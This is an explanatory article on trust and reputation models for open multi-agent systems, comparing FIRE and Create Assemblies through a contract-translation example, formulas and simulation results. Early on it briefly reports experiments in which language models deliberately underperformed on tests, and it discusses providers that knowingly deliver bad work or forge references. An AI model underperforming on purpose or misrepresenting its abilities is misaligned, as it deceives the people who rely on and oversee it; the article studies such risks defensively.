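# How trust and reputation mechanisms in open multi-agent systems handle incapable and malicious providers

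## Incapable and malicious providers, and who is assumed honest

In an open multi-agent system, software agents belong to different owners, join and leave freely, and have no common authority over them. They use trust and reputation mechanisms to decide which other agents to rely on. Researchers have worked on these mechanisms since the 1990s for online markets, peer-to-peer networks and networks of small devices, and the same problem now arises with AI agents that take on work for one another.

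Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, defined openness this way and drew three consequences from it. Agents with different owners are likely to look after their own interests and may be unreliable. No agent can know everything about the others, because gathering that knowledge would take too many resources or be impossible. No central authority can control all the agents.

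Suppose a small firm's software agent needs a Georgian supply contract translated into English by tomorrow morning. The agent runs on a cheap model that can barely handle Georgian, so it looks for another agent to do the work and finds six, all run by companies it has never dealt with. The firm's agent is the *consumer*, the agent that needs a task done, and the six are *providers*, agents that may do it. (Research papers often say trustor or requester for the consumer and trustee for the provider.) *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol of April 2025, which standardises how agents from different makers discover each other and communicate. Such a protocol can help the consumer find the six providers, but the consumer still has to guess which of them can translate the contract.

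That guess is a matter of trust, which Huynh and colleagues define as one agent's own estimate of the probability that another will perform a particular action, made before it can observe the action and when it has a stake in the outcome. A *trust value* is a consumer's numerical estimate of how well a given provider will perform. *Reputation* is an estimate of a provider that draws on other agents' experience of it, and a *witness* is a consumer that reports its past dealings to another consumer. If a second firm's agent reports that one of the six translators has done three contracts for it and botched one, that agent is a witness. An identity certificate shows who the translator is, which a security system must establish before it lets a user in, but Huynh and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the translator will do the job reliably.

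### Cannot and will not

Suppose the consumer picks one of the six and gets back a contract in which the penalty clause means the opposite of the original. The provider may lack the Georgian, the legal vocabulary or the computing time, which makes it an *incapable provider*, whatever it intends. It is a *malicious provider* if it knowingly delivered bad work when it could have done better or turned the job down, perhaps because a hasty draft costs it a tenth as much or a competitor of the firm is paying it. "Malicious" is a little strong for a provider that only cuts corners, but the consumer's contract is just as wrong. For software, "knowingly" refers to what the program pursues, usually on its owner's behalf, and doesn't imply an inner life.

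A provider can be both incapable and malicious, for example if it cannot translate Georgian, has good evidence that it cannot, and accepts a fee for the translation anyway.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations with unknown objectives, as happens in an open system. They also cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests while keeping the ability elsewhere.

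Theorists of trust drew the line between "cannot" and "will not" long before. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, separate the belief that another agent is able to produce a result from the belief that it will actually do so. For an agent with goals of its own, the belief that it will do so comes down to two things: it intends to do the task, and it will not change its mind halfway. They write the degree of trust as a product:

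degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is the strength of the trusting agent's belief, from 0 to 1, and opportunity means outside conditions, such as whether the network is up. If opportunity is 1, a translator with ability 0.5 and willingness 0.9 scores 0.45, and so does one with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.5.

Castelfranchi and Falcone were arguing against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of risk. They conceded that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but replied that an agent may reasonably decide differently at the same odds depending on what the odds consist of, and that the ways of improving the odds differ too. A consumer choosing among six translators for a single contract, however, needs only the product of the factors, because the highest score gets the job whatever the reason for a low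 one. The individual factors start to matter when the consumer wants to do something about a low score or has a different kind of document to send.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, attribute trustworthiness in the workplace to ability, benevolence and integrity, which can vary independently. Ability is specific to a domain, so someone who excels at technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer, and a translator good at legal Georgian may be poor at medical Georgian. Benevolence and integrity are both parts of willingness. Benevolence is goodwill towards the particular party that does the trusting, while integrity means keeping to principles which that party accepts. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager of doubtful integrity who looks after one favourite employee at other people's expense. That employee's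 praise would be sincere but of little use to anybody else, which is a problem for any mechanism that passes experience from one consumer to another.

Economists draw a related distinction based on what the buyer cannot see. It may be a lasting characteristic of the seller, such as skill (a *hidden type*), or what the seller does after the deal is made, such as how much effort goes into the work (a *hidden action*). The resulting problems are usually called adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. Spagnolo and Dini, in a chapter on reputation in procurement, trace both to contracts that omit what a court could not verify.

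*Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (Jurca, 2007) retells George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, which illustrates the effects of hidden type. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find it too low and withdraw, so average quality and the price keep falling until only the worst cars are for sale. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) deals only with hidden action. In its model, everybody knows the sellers' costs and abilities, each seller chooses between two levels of effort, and the mechanism's only purpose is to induce the higher level as often as possible.

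Jurca distinguishes two roles for reputation, signalling and sanctioning. Signalling reveals sellers' lasting qualities so that buyers can find capable partners. Sanctioning means that a seller who cheats now loses business later. Signalling suits the problem of incapable providers and sanctioning that of malicious ones, but the two overlap, because a settled habit of cheating is also a lasting hidden trait that signalling can reveal.

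### Telling the causes apart

A single bad result can come from an incapable provider or a malicious one. Jurca's thesis opens with a letter from the early eleventh century in which Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, accounts for pepper he had sold for his partner in Alexandria. The market was in a slump and he sold it for 133. The night before the ships sailed, new buyers arrived, and Khalluf got 140 to 142 for his own pepper. To his partner, a price of 133 could look like poor judgement, bad luck or theft. A merchant could easily report a low price and keep the difference, and no court could establish what pepper had sold for in Sicily. Khalluf, who wrote that he had feared suspicion, put the profitable sale of his own pepper into the partnership's account.

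The consumer with the botched penalty clause is in much the same position as the partner in Alexandria. More results will help only if the consumer records more than the score. Suppose translators A and B have each done twenty documents, ten easy and ten hard, and that customers paid in advance for half of each kind. Each has failed ten times. If customers rate every success +1 and every failure −1, both translators average 0. But A failed on the ten hard documents, while B failed on the ten that were paid for in advance. A seems to lack skill, whereas B evidently has it and uses it when payment depends on the result.

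Real records are messier than this. If a provider fails more often on harder documents, regardless of the customer or the fee, that suggests incapacity, but a provider that shirks will also tend to shirk on hard documents because they take the most effort. It is more informative to compare equally hard contracts that differ in what the provider stands to gain. If the provider does good work when the consumer can check it and bad work when the consumer cannot, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Tomašev and colleagues stress that tasks differ widely in how easily they can be checked, from formal proofs, which software can check, to open-ended research, which requires either a trustworthy provider or expensive oversight. A consumer that doesn't know Georgian can't easily check a translation, so it might do well to slip in a passage whose correct translation it already has.

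Failure that varies with the client is also evidence of malice, for a similar reason. A provider's knowledge of Georgian does not depend on who is asking, so a provider that serves large clients well and newcomers badly, on comparable documents, is making a choice. A consumer cannot see this pattern in its own ratings alone. It has to compare them with witnesses' reports, so the strength of this evidence depends on the witnesses' honesty.

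A provider that knows its limits and means no harm will turn the Georgian contract down if it can do so without penalty. Accepting the contract and then failing therefore counts against a provider, but this is weaker evidence when the provider is a current AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that language models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, and that a trained bias towards pleasing users and following instructions may make an agent reluctant to reject a request. Such an agent will accept work it is going to fail at without intending any harm. Repeated failure is stronger evidence. If a provider has had clear feedback on three failed Georgian contracts and accepts a fourth, it either disregards the feedback or cannot learn from it, and a consumer should avoid it in both cases.

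Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that a provider's behaviour may change because of malice or a shortage of resources, such as a low battery. A sudden drop in quality is therefore weaker evidence of malice than it may seem.

In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a market in which buyers' ratings became less biased. Buyers grew significantly more satisfied with sellers, yet sellers did not leave in greater numbers. If the main problem had been incapable sellers, better information should have driven some of them out. The result suggests instead that many sellers could have done better all along, though it doesn't show which ones.

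### Why the remedy differs

Translator A stops failing if the consumer sends it only easy documents and gives the hard ones to another provider. Fining A would not improve its Georgian, though it might lead A to turn down work it cannot do. Sorting documents by difficulty does not help with B, because B is no safer with easy documents than with hard ones. The consumer has to change what B gains from bad work, by paying on delivery, making sure B loses later business if it has a bad record, or no longer dealing with B. Castelfranchi and Falcone extend the point to failures caused by something outside the provider, where the right response is safeguards and better infrastructure.

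A consumer that mistakes the incapable provider A for a cheat and bars it loses a good translator of easy documents. One that mistakes the malicious provider B for a beginner, and gives it simpler work in the hope that it will improve, keeps paying for bad translations. When the consumer cannot tell which kind of provider it has, it can still avoid that provider for this kind of task. This is sensible in either case and requires only a low trust value. But one consumer's avoidance gives a cheat little reason to stop as long as new customers keep arriving.

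### Four honesty assumptions

Most of the evidence discussed so far is what somebody reports. An *honesty assumption* is a premise, stated or unstated, that some party reports truthfully or follows the protocol. *Trust and Reputation* (Joseph, Sierra and Giunchiglia, 2007) sorts trust models by how much dishonesty they allow for. The simplest treat every agent as honest, some allow agents to hide information but never lie, and some include a specific defence against liars. Who is assumed honest, and about what, matters just as much to a designer, because a mechanism can depend heavily on one party's honesty and hardly at all on another's.

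| Honesty assumption | What fails when it is false |
|---|---|
| Consumers rate truthfully | The provider's record is wrong at the source, with good work entered as bad or bad as good. |
| Witnesses report truthfully | Consumers hire or avoid a provider they have never used because of an invented history. |
| Providers describe their ability truthfully | The consumer picks a translator for skills that exist only in its advertisement. |
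| Providers decline what they cannot do | Tasks go to providers that will fail at them, and the consumer finds out from the result. |

Truthful rating and truthful witnessing are separate assumptions. A consumer that keeps its ratings to itself has no reason to falsify them, so truthful rating is an assumption only when the consumer shares its ratings, for instance as feedback to the provider or in a public record. A witness answers another consumer's question about a third party, and can lie even when its private records are accurate.

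Describing one's abilities is also separate from declining work. A translator may state openly that its Georgian is basic and still accept the contract, or it may accept without publishing any description. Joseph and colleagues treat false descriptions as a particular hazard of open systems, where agents fill roles that require certain capabilities, can lie about having them, and can profit from the difference between the service they advertise and the service they deliver. An overconfident provider can also deliver less than it advertises, without lying. A mechanism that relies on providers to decline work they cannot do well therefore needs them to judge their own abilities accurately as well as be honest.

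The main models rest on explicit assumptions about who is honest. Huynh and colleagues assume that agents are willing to share their experiences and report them honestly. They call this unrealistic for an open system and leave lying to future work. Lygizou and Kalles assume instead that no provider is selfish or malicious, and that a provider stays out of a task only when it rates its own chances as low. They note that most trust models also assume honest consumers, which is often unrealistic. Jurca makes the same criticism of online reputation systems and reports growing evidence that some users manipulate their ratings. When such a model does well in a simulation, the result may therefore show that it copes with incapable providers, but not how it would perform against malicious ones or false reports.

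### Who makes the decision

Which of these assumptions a designer must accept depends largely on an earlier choice about whether the consumer or the provider decides who does the task.

In FIRE, the model of Huynh and colleagues, the consumer itself combines its own ratings with evidence from other sources to work out a trust value for each of the six translators, then hires one. Malicious and incapable translators both get bad ratings, so the consumer can avoid either without knowing which is which. The model is weakest for a consumer with no experience of the six, which must rely on what others tell it and therefore on their honesty.

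In Create Assemblies (CA), Lygizou and Kalles's model, the provider decides whether to take a job. The consumer broadcasts its request to the translators within reach. Each translator keeps a *connection weight*, a number from 0 to 1, for that consumer and task, and takes the job only if the weight reaches a set *threshold*. The consumer holds no weights and does not choose among the translators. CA does not use witness reports, so false ones cannot affect it. But it depends on providers to decline what they cannot do, and on consumers to give truthful feedback, because feedback changes the weights. A malicious translator can ignore its weight and take the contract. Lygizou and Kalles accept that if consumers cannot select providers, something else must give providers a reason to serve them honestly.

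The consumer and the providers can also share the decision. Lygizou and Kalles describe ConTrust, a model for networks of connected devices, in which the consumer broadcasts the task, providers judge whether they are able and willing to do it, and the consumer picks from those that volunteer. A weak translator that knows its limits will drop out, but a dishonest one can still volunteer, so the consumer still needs evidence to detect it.

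## Choosing a provider from ratings the consumer gathers

In FIRE, the consumer computes a trust value for a translator from each of up to four sources and combines these into one overall value. It then hires the translator with the highest overall value or, especially early on, tries one it knows nothing about.

### Recording ratings and letting them age

When a finished translation arrives, the consumer rates it from −1 (absolutely negative) to +1 (absolutely positive), with 0 as neutral. It stores the rating with the names of both agents, the transaction, and the aspect of the service rated. In an example from Huynh and colleagues, a subscriber to a news service rates topicality, quality and honesty separately. The firm's agent might rate accuracy and punctuality. It keeps only its latest ratings of each provider (ten in the simulations), because memory is limited and old ratings go out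 of date.

A rating also loses weight as it ages:

weight = e^(−age/λ)

The constant λ sets the speed. The simulations use λ = −5/ln 0.5, or about 7.2, which halves a rating's weight every five rounds. A rating from the current round has a weight of 1, one from five rounds ago 0.5, and one from ten rounds ago 0.25. The trust value is the weighted mean:

trust value = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

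Suppose a translator earned +0.8 ten rounds ago, +0.8 five rounds ago and −0.4 just now. The plain average is 0.4. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the weighted mean is (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4)/1.75, or about 0.11, because the recent failure has more weight than the two older successes combined.

FIRE takes most of its method for using a consumer's own experience from an earlier model, Regret, but weights ratings by age differently. Regret weighted each rating in proportion to the time when the consumer recorded it. Ratings from times 1 and 2 therefore got weights of one third and two thirds, while ratings from times 100 and 101 got almost equal weights, although the ratings in each pair were one unit of time apart. In FIRE, the weight depends only on the rating's age.

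The half-life determines how fast a consumer notices a change in a provider's performance. If a translator has earned +0.8 in each of the last ten rounds and then starts earning −0.8, its trust value turns negative after the fourth bad contract, compared with the sixth under a plain average of the latest ten ratings. A shorter half-life would reveal the change sooner, but the estimate would then rest on two or three contracts, any of which might have gone wrong by chance. The half-life also needs a unit of time that suits how often the consumer buys. Five days is too short for a firm that buys one translation a month, because last month's rating would carry less than 2% of the weight of today's.

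### How far to rely on a trust value

A trust value alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation* gives the example of one success in two interactions and 100 successes in 200, which both yield a probability of 0.5. FIRE therefore attaches a reliability from 0 to 1 to each trust value, by multiplying two measures:

rating reliability = 1 − e^(−γ × sum of weights)

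deviation reliability = 1 − ½ × (weighted average distance of the ratings from the trust value)

The first measure rises with the number and freshness of the ratings. In the simulations γ is −ln 0.5, so one fresh rating gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The second measure falls when the ratings disagree. The translator with ratings of +0.8, +0.8 and −0.4 scores about 0.70 on the first and 0.71 on the second, for a reliability of about 0.50. A translator with a single fresh rating has about the same reliability, so here the disagreement cancels the benefit of two more ratings.

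### The four sources

Huynh and colleagues call the trust a consumer builds from its own past dealings *interaction trust*. It doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty, but a consumer that has just arrived has no past dealings to build it from.

*Role-based trust* comes from rules that the consumer's owner writes. Each rule names the roles of the two agents, the rating to expect, and how strongly the owner believes it, from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary seller is expected to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed (−0.2, with strength 0.3). In another, a team-mate, such as an agent with the same owner, is expected to be completely honest (1.0, with strength 1.0). The strength replaces the age-based weight in the formula for the trust value. If two rules conflict, both count, and their disagreement lowers the reliability.

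*Witness reputation* uses other consumers' ratings, which the consumer has to find. In the simulations, the consumer asks two acquaintances that are likely to know the translator. An acquaintance that has dealt with the translator sends its ratings, and one that hasn't names two others to ask. The search ends when the consumer has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals reaches a length of five. Even honest ratings can mislead the consumer, because service quality in the simulations falls with distance. A provider that is excellent for a nearby witness may be mediocre for a consumer far away.

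The fourth source, *certified reputation*, was new with FIRE. After each job, the provider asks its customer for a signed rating. It keeps the ratings it likes and shows them to prospective customers, much as a job applicant supplies references. The signature proves who wrote the rating and that nobody has altered it. *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents this as a remedy for two weaknesses of the older sources. Direct experience takes many interactions to build up, and witnesses are self-interested agents that may not share what they know without getting something in return. Providers, by contrast, have an incentive to collect good references. Each customer has to write its reference only once, and the contract for the job can require it.

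The drawback is that the provider picks which references to show. A translator that has succeeded ten times in twenty contracts can present ten genuine ratings of +1. These references give a trust value of 1, while the full record would give roughly 0. Leaving out the failures also makes the ratings agree perfectly, which raises the deviation reliability to 1, higher than an honest selection would give. A consumer could ask for references from the ten most recent contracts instead, but it would need some way to check that none was missing.

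References can also be too favourable because customers give them directly to the providers they rate. A provider that receives a bad reference may retaliate, or offer the customer better treatment next time in exchange for a better reference. Huynh and colleagues note this problem and leave it to future work.

### Combining the sources

FIRE merges the trust values into one by taking another weighted mean. The weight of each source is a fixed coefficient multiplied by the source's reliability:

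overall trust value = sum of (coefficient × reliability × trust value) / sum of (coefficient × reliability)

The default coefficients in the simulations are 2.0 for the consumer's own experience, 2.0 for role-based rules, 1.0 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. They reflect a judgement, not estimates from data, that first-hand evidence and the owner's rules are the most dependable and that references are exaggerated. The designer of a real system would have to choose new values.

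Suppose the firm's agent has the following evidence about one translator, and no role-based rule applies:

| Source | Trust value | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Witnesses | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| References | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The overall trust value is (0.96 − 0.10 + 0.225)/2.35, or about 0.46. The unfavourable witnesses lower it below the consumer's own estimate of 0.6, while the highly favourable references barely raise it. FIRE also computes an overall reliability by dividing the sum of the weights by the sum of all four coefficients, which here gives 2.35/5.5, or about 0.43.

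The low coefficient protects a consumer from flattering references only if it has other evidence to set against them. Without the consumer's own experience, the same witnesses and references give a trust value of about 0.17. With references alone, the value is 0.9, because the weight of a single source cancels out of the mean. The overall reliability would then be below 0.05, which should serve as a warning, but the selection rule in the simulations uses only the trust value. Newcomers, which need references most, are therefore also the most easily misled by them. A designer could fix this by requiring a minimum reliability for important contracts.

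### Known and untried providers

Suppose the first translator the firm's agent hires is adequate and earns +0.3. If the agent has no other evidence and always hires the best translator it knows, it will send this one every later contract and never discover that another of the six would have earned +0.8. The agent therefore needs to explore, even though it will sometimes hire a bad translator.

In the simulations, Huynh and colleagues have the consumer sort the providers into those with a trust value and those without one. It can then hire the best of the first group or pick one at random from the second. For the best known provider, the expected return is the gain that its trust value predicts. For an untried provider, it is the average gain the consumer has observed across providers so far. A standard method called Boltzmann exploration turns the two expected returns into probabilities:

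probability of an option = e^(its expected return/T) / sum of e^(expected return/T) over both options

The temperature, T, starts high and falls over time. Suppose the best translator the consumer knows promises a gain of 4, and the average gain so far is 1. The consumer tries an unknown translator 43% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 5% of the time at a temperature of 1. It therefore explores most at the start, when it knows little and has many contracts left in which to use what it learns.

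This exploration covers only providers with no trust value. A single bad rating moves a provider into the other group, where the consumer chooses it only if its trust value is the highest. Ageing doesn't raise that value, because the weight of a lone rating cancels out, and a −0.5 from fifty rounds ago still gives −0.5. The value's reliability will have dropped to almost nothing, so any fresh report or reference will outweigh it. Without such evidence, a translator that did its first contract badly but has since improved its Georgian gets no second chance from that consumer.

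A provider that joins after the temperature has fallen also struggles to get a first contract because it has neither ratings nor references. Huynh and colleagues suggest that it join an organisation that vouches for its members' quality, as a car dealer becomes an authorised dealer. Consumers can then recognise it through a role-based rule.

### When to hire nobody

The selection rule ranks providers but sets no minimum, and a consumer in the simulations always hires a provider when it needs the service. In one experiment, all 100 providers were bad. Consumers using FIRE lost less than those choosing at random, but they still lost, because a bad provider's average performance lies between −10 and 0. A consumer that can leave the job undone, or do it itself, needs a threshold below which it hires nobody.

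The threshold follows from the stakes. Let G be what the consumer gains if the provider succeeds, L what it loses if the provider fails, and p the probability of success, with gains and losses measured against not hiring. Hiring pays on average if

p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L/(G + L)

If the firm gains 5 from an accurate contract and loses 10 from a botched penalty clause, hiring the translator is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 10/15, or two thirds. If the firm also gains 5 from a good newsletter but loses only 1 from a bad one, the chance need only exceed one sixth. It therefore makes sense to try out an unknown translator on low-stakes work.

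The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, states the same condition as betting odds: a person should trust if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing signed. If the shipowner's future business was worth, say, £10,000 to the bank, the manager had to be more than 95% sure of repayment. Coleman adds that people in this position seek information to move their estimate well away from the threshold, in either direction. By the same reasoning, a consumer has little use for another witness if no plausible report could move its estimate across the threshold.

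A trust value in FIRE is an expected rating between −1 and +1, so the consumer has to convert it before comparing it with a probability. If every success earns +1 and every failure −1, the probability of success is (trust value + 1)/2, and a threshold of two thirds corresponds to a trust value of one third. The translator with an overall trust value of 0.46 has an estimated 73% chance of success and gets the contract. The consumer without experience of its own, whose estimate was 0.17, would put the chance at 58% and decline. The consumer that had seen only the references would put it at 95% and hire. If ratings are graded in proportion to what the consumer gains or loses, the conversion is unnecessary and the threshold is a trust value of zero.

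The formula assumes that the consumer cares only about the average result. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a sensible agent may also cap the damage it will risk, and refuse any deal whose failure would be intolerable, however unlikely the failure or large the gain. A firm that could go bankrupt over one mistranslated clause would benefit from such a cap. Josang and Lo Presti (2004), in *Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust*, observed that few trust models explicitly account for risk. FIRE does not, so a designer who wants a cap has to add it.

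### Why a low score does not reveal the cause

FIRE's calculation does not include a provider's reasons for failing. Suppose translator A fails on hard documents, translator B fails when customers pay in advance, and their failures occur in the same rounds. FIRE then gives them the same trust value and reliability. Both have about a 50% chance of success, so a consumer with a threshold of two thirds hires neither for the contract. Separate ratings for easy and hard documents, or for different payment methods, would reveal the difference, but each split leaves shorter and therefore less reliable records.

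The simulated providers have no motives. Those that Huynh and colleagues call "exploiting" simply give consumers a negative return. The findings therefore apply to incapable providers, and to malicious ones if they also perform badly on average and do not adapt to the mechanism. They do not cover a provider that saves its bad work for the most valuable contracts, whose record on small jobs will make it look safer than it is.

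### The original experiments

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated world in which all providers offer the same service. The standard population has 100 providers, scattered over a sphere. Ten are good, with an average performance between 5 and 10; 40 are ordinary, between 0 and 5; 45 are bad, between −10 and 0; and five are intermittent, with random results between −5 and 5. Each group of 500 consumers uses one selection method, and each simulation runs for 500 rounds. They measured utility gain, which is the value a consumer gets from one interaction, on a scale from −10 to +10.

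One comparison group chose providers at random. Another used SPORAS, a centralised system that collects every consumer's ratings and publishes a single reputation for each provider. In a separate experiment, Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with a version that lacked references. They left out role-based rules, which depend too much on the application. The averages for early interactions were:

| Method of selection | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
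|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | | |
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | | |
| Own experience and witnesses | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| The same plus references (FIRE) | 0.71 | 2.08 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

FIRE led SPORAS from the second interaction and settled about 2 points ahead. Huynh and colleagues write that it led from the first, which their figures contradict, but the discrepancy matters little because FIRE's first-interaction average differed by almost 0.9 between the two experiments. FIRE led despite using much less information. After 20 rounds, a consumer using FIRE based each trust value on about four ratings, compared with about 28 for SPORAS. Huynh and colleagues attribute the result to how the two systems treat distance. SPORAS gives equal weight to ratings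 from consumers near a provider and far from it, whereas FIRE favours the consumer's own experience, which reflects the service it will actually receive. FIRE's advantage may well be smaller where a provider serves everyone equally well.

References made the biggest difference at the start. By the fifth interaction, consumers with references were gaining 5.02 and those without were gaining 0.40. Consumers relying on their own experience alone needed more than 100 interactions to reach a reasonable level, and even then they gained less than consumers with references after five. The experiment with references also ran about 15 times faster than the one with witnesses, because consumers didn't have to search for anybody.

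An earlier test did show that flattering references can do slight harm. In *FIRE*, a shorter paper from 2004, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt found that references added 1.5 points on the first interaction and kept consumers who used them ahead of those who didn't for the first 44. After that the two groups performed about equally, but the consumers with references occasionally fell slightly behind, which the researchers attribute to providers always showing their best ratings. That version had somewhat different formulas and only ten bad providers in 100, so its figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. The result suggests that a consumer should give references less weight as its own experience grows. FIRE already does this to some extent, because the reliability of the consumer's own ratings rises.

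When all the providers were intermittent, no method helped, because random past performance doesn't predict future performance. All three groups fluctuated between −1 and 0. Changes that left some pattern to learn did much less harm. In further experiments, FIRE stayed at around 6 when up to 2% of providers were replaced each round, and also when each provider had a 10% chance per round of drifting by up to one point. It stayed at around 4 when each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, such as from good to bad. With every kind of change at once, FIRE stayed between 4 and 5, while SPORAS did no better than random choice.

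### Willing and honest witnesses

All these results rest on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, which Huynh and colleagues state as "Agents are willing to share their experiences with others" and "Agents are honest in exchanging information with one another." Yet they also list three properties that a trust model for open systems must have, and the third is that it "should be robust against possible lying from agents". They accept in their conclusion that FIRE has only the first two, since it draws on several sources and lets each agent evaluate trust for itself.

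The gap matters because the rapid early gains came from witness reports and references, which are the sources that can contain lies. In the simulations, providers may choose their references, but every reference is true. In a real system, a malicious translator could have accomplices sign false references, and the signatures would still be valid. As a remedy, the formulas would let a consumer weight each report by its author's credibility as well as its age. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006), a doctoral thesis completed a few months later, adds such a method.

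Even an honest witness may not bother to answer. Huynh and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure that witnesses respond, for example through an agreement to share ratings or a payment for each request. A payment gives witnesses a reason to reply, but not to reply truthfully.

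## Letting providers decide with connection weights and a threshold

FIRE requires a lot of work from the consumer before it can hire a provider, whereas in Create Assemblies (CA) the provider does most of that work. Lygizou and Kalles (2024), in *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions*, call FIRE a pull model because the consumer picks a provider directly, and CA a push model because the consumer advertises the task and the providers decide who does it.

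CA is inspired by synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons. Plasticity lets neurons form groups called assemblies, which scientists think store words and memories. In CA, the connection runs from a provider to a consumer, and success strengthens it while failure weakens it. The analogy explains the model's name but is not evidence that the weights are accurate.

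Lygizou and Kalles introduced CA in 2022. Their 2024 paper, *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, presents CA v2, a version adapted to providers whose abilities change over time.

### From request to feedback

The firm's agent broadcasts a request to all translators within range, stating the category of work (here, translating a Georgian contract) and the quality required. CA treats each combination of category and quality as a separate task, so an excellent translation and an adequate one have separate weights.

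Each translator stores the request in a list and creates a connection with this consumer for this task if it doesn't already have one. The connection's starting weight is the average of the translator's weights for the same task with other consumers, or 0.5 if it has none. A translator with weights of 0.70 and 0.40 for two other consumers starts at 0.55 with the firm.

Lygizou and Kalles explain that, at each time step, the translator takes the request with the highest weight from its list and checks three conditions. First, the job must still be open as far as the translator can tell, which a mobile robot might have to go and look to find out. Second, the translator must have the access and resources to do the job. Third, the weight must be at least the threshold, which is 0.5 in the simulations. If all three conditions are met, the translator does the job. Otherwise, it drops the request.

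The algorithm's pseudocode requires a weight equal to or above the threshold, and the phrase "not exceed" in the prose description is a mistake. A translator with no experience starts with a weight of exactly 0.5, the same as the threshold, so it would never take a first job if the weight had to be higher.

A translator first considers the request for which it has the highest weight, but weights are not compared between translators. If one translator has a weight of 0.51 for the firm's contract and another has 0.95, both are willing, and whichever takes the job first does it. A consumer using CA may therefore end up with the weaker of the two.

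After the job, the consumer sends the translator a performance rating. The translator compares the rating with the quality requested to decide whether it succeeded, then adjusts the weight. The published pseudocode for CA v2 places this adjustment after the three checks whether or not the provider did any work, so a literal implementation could lower a weight for a job the provider declined. In Lygizou and Kalles's worked examples, declining leaves the weight unchanged, so implementations should adjust the weight only after a completed job.

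### Asking for less when nobody accepts

Since CA doesn't rank the willing providers, it needs another way to steer work towards the good ones. The consumer does this by asking for the best quality first. The simulations have five levels, defined by the utility gain that counts as success:

| Quality requested | Utility gain needed |
|---|---|
| PERFECT | 10 |
| GOOD | at least 5 |
| OK | at least 0 |
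| BAD | at least −5 |
| WORST | at least −10 |

The consumer broadcasts a request for PERFECT and waits, for one second in the simulations. If nobody has done the job by then, it asks for GOOD, and so on down the table. A translator that has learnt it cannot produce PERFECT work ignores the first request but may answer a later one, after a better translator has had the chance to take the job.

Lygizou and Kalles assume that the wait is long enough for any capable provider within range to do the job, and that any consumer can manage with lower quality. The second assumption doesn't suit a firm about to sign a contract. At the WORST level every result counts as a success, so even the poorest translator always succeeds and its weight keeps rising. The firm's agent should stop at the lowest level it can use, perhaps GOOD, and leave the job undone if nobody accepts.

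The quality levels also let a provider return to a task it has given up on. Suppose a translator has failed at GOOD contracts for the firm and its weight for them has fallen below 0.5. It later accepts an OK contract from the firm and achieves a 6, which would have been enough for GOOD. The translator then resets its weight for GOOD contracts to 0.5 and may try one again. The rule applies only to harder tasks of the same category for the same consumer. The reset also depends on the firm asking for an OK contract, which it won't do while other translators accept its requests for GOOD ones.

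### How success and failure change a weight

CA uses one formula after a success and another after a failure:

success: new weight = w + α(1 − w)

failure: new weight = max(0, w − β(1 − w))

Here w is the old weight, and the constants α and β, both 0.1 in the simulations, set the size of the changes. If a translator's weight starts at 0.55, it rises to 0.595 after a success and drops to 0.505 after a failure.

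The figures in the rest of this analysis follow from the two formulas, but Lygizou and Kalles did not publish them. Both formulas depend on 1 − w, the gap between the weight and 1. A success multiplies the gap by 0.9, and a failure multiplies it by 1.1 until the weight reaches zero. A failure therefore lowers the weight least when the weight is high. It lowers a weight of 0.5 by 0.05, but a weight of 0.94 by only 0.006.

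Suppose a translator starts with a weight of 0.5, succeeds in 20 contracts for the firm, and then loses its ability to translate Georgian because of a faulty software update. The gap between its weight and 1 has shrunk to 0.5 × 0.9^20, or about 0.061, so the weight is 0.939. The translator will fail 23 contracts in a row before the gap exceeds 0.5 and it starts to decline contracts. Until then, a consumer using CA cannot refuse the translator. In FIRE, a trust value built on ten ratings of +0.8 turned negative after four ratings of −0.8, and the consumer could then go elsewhere.

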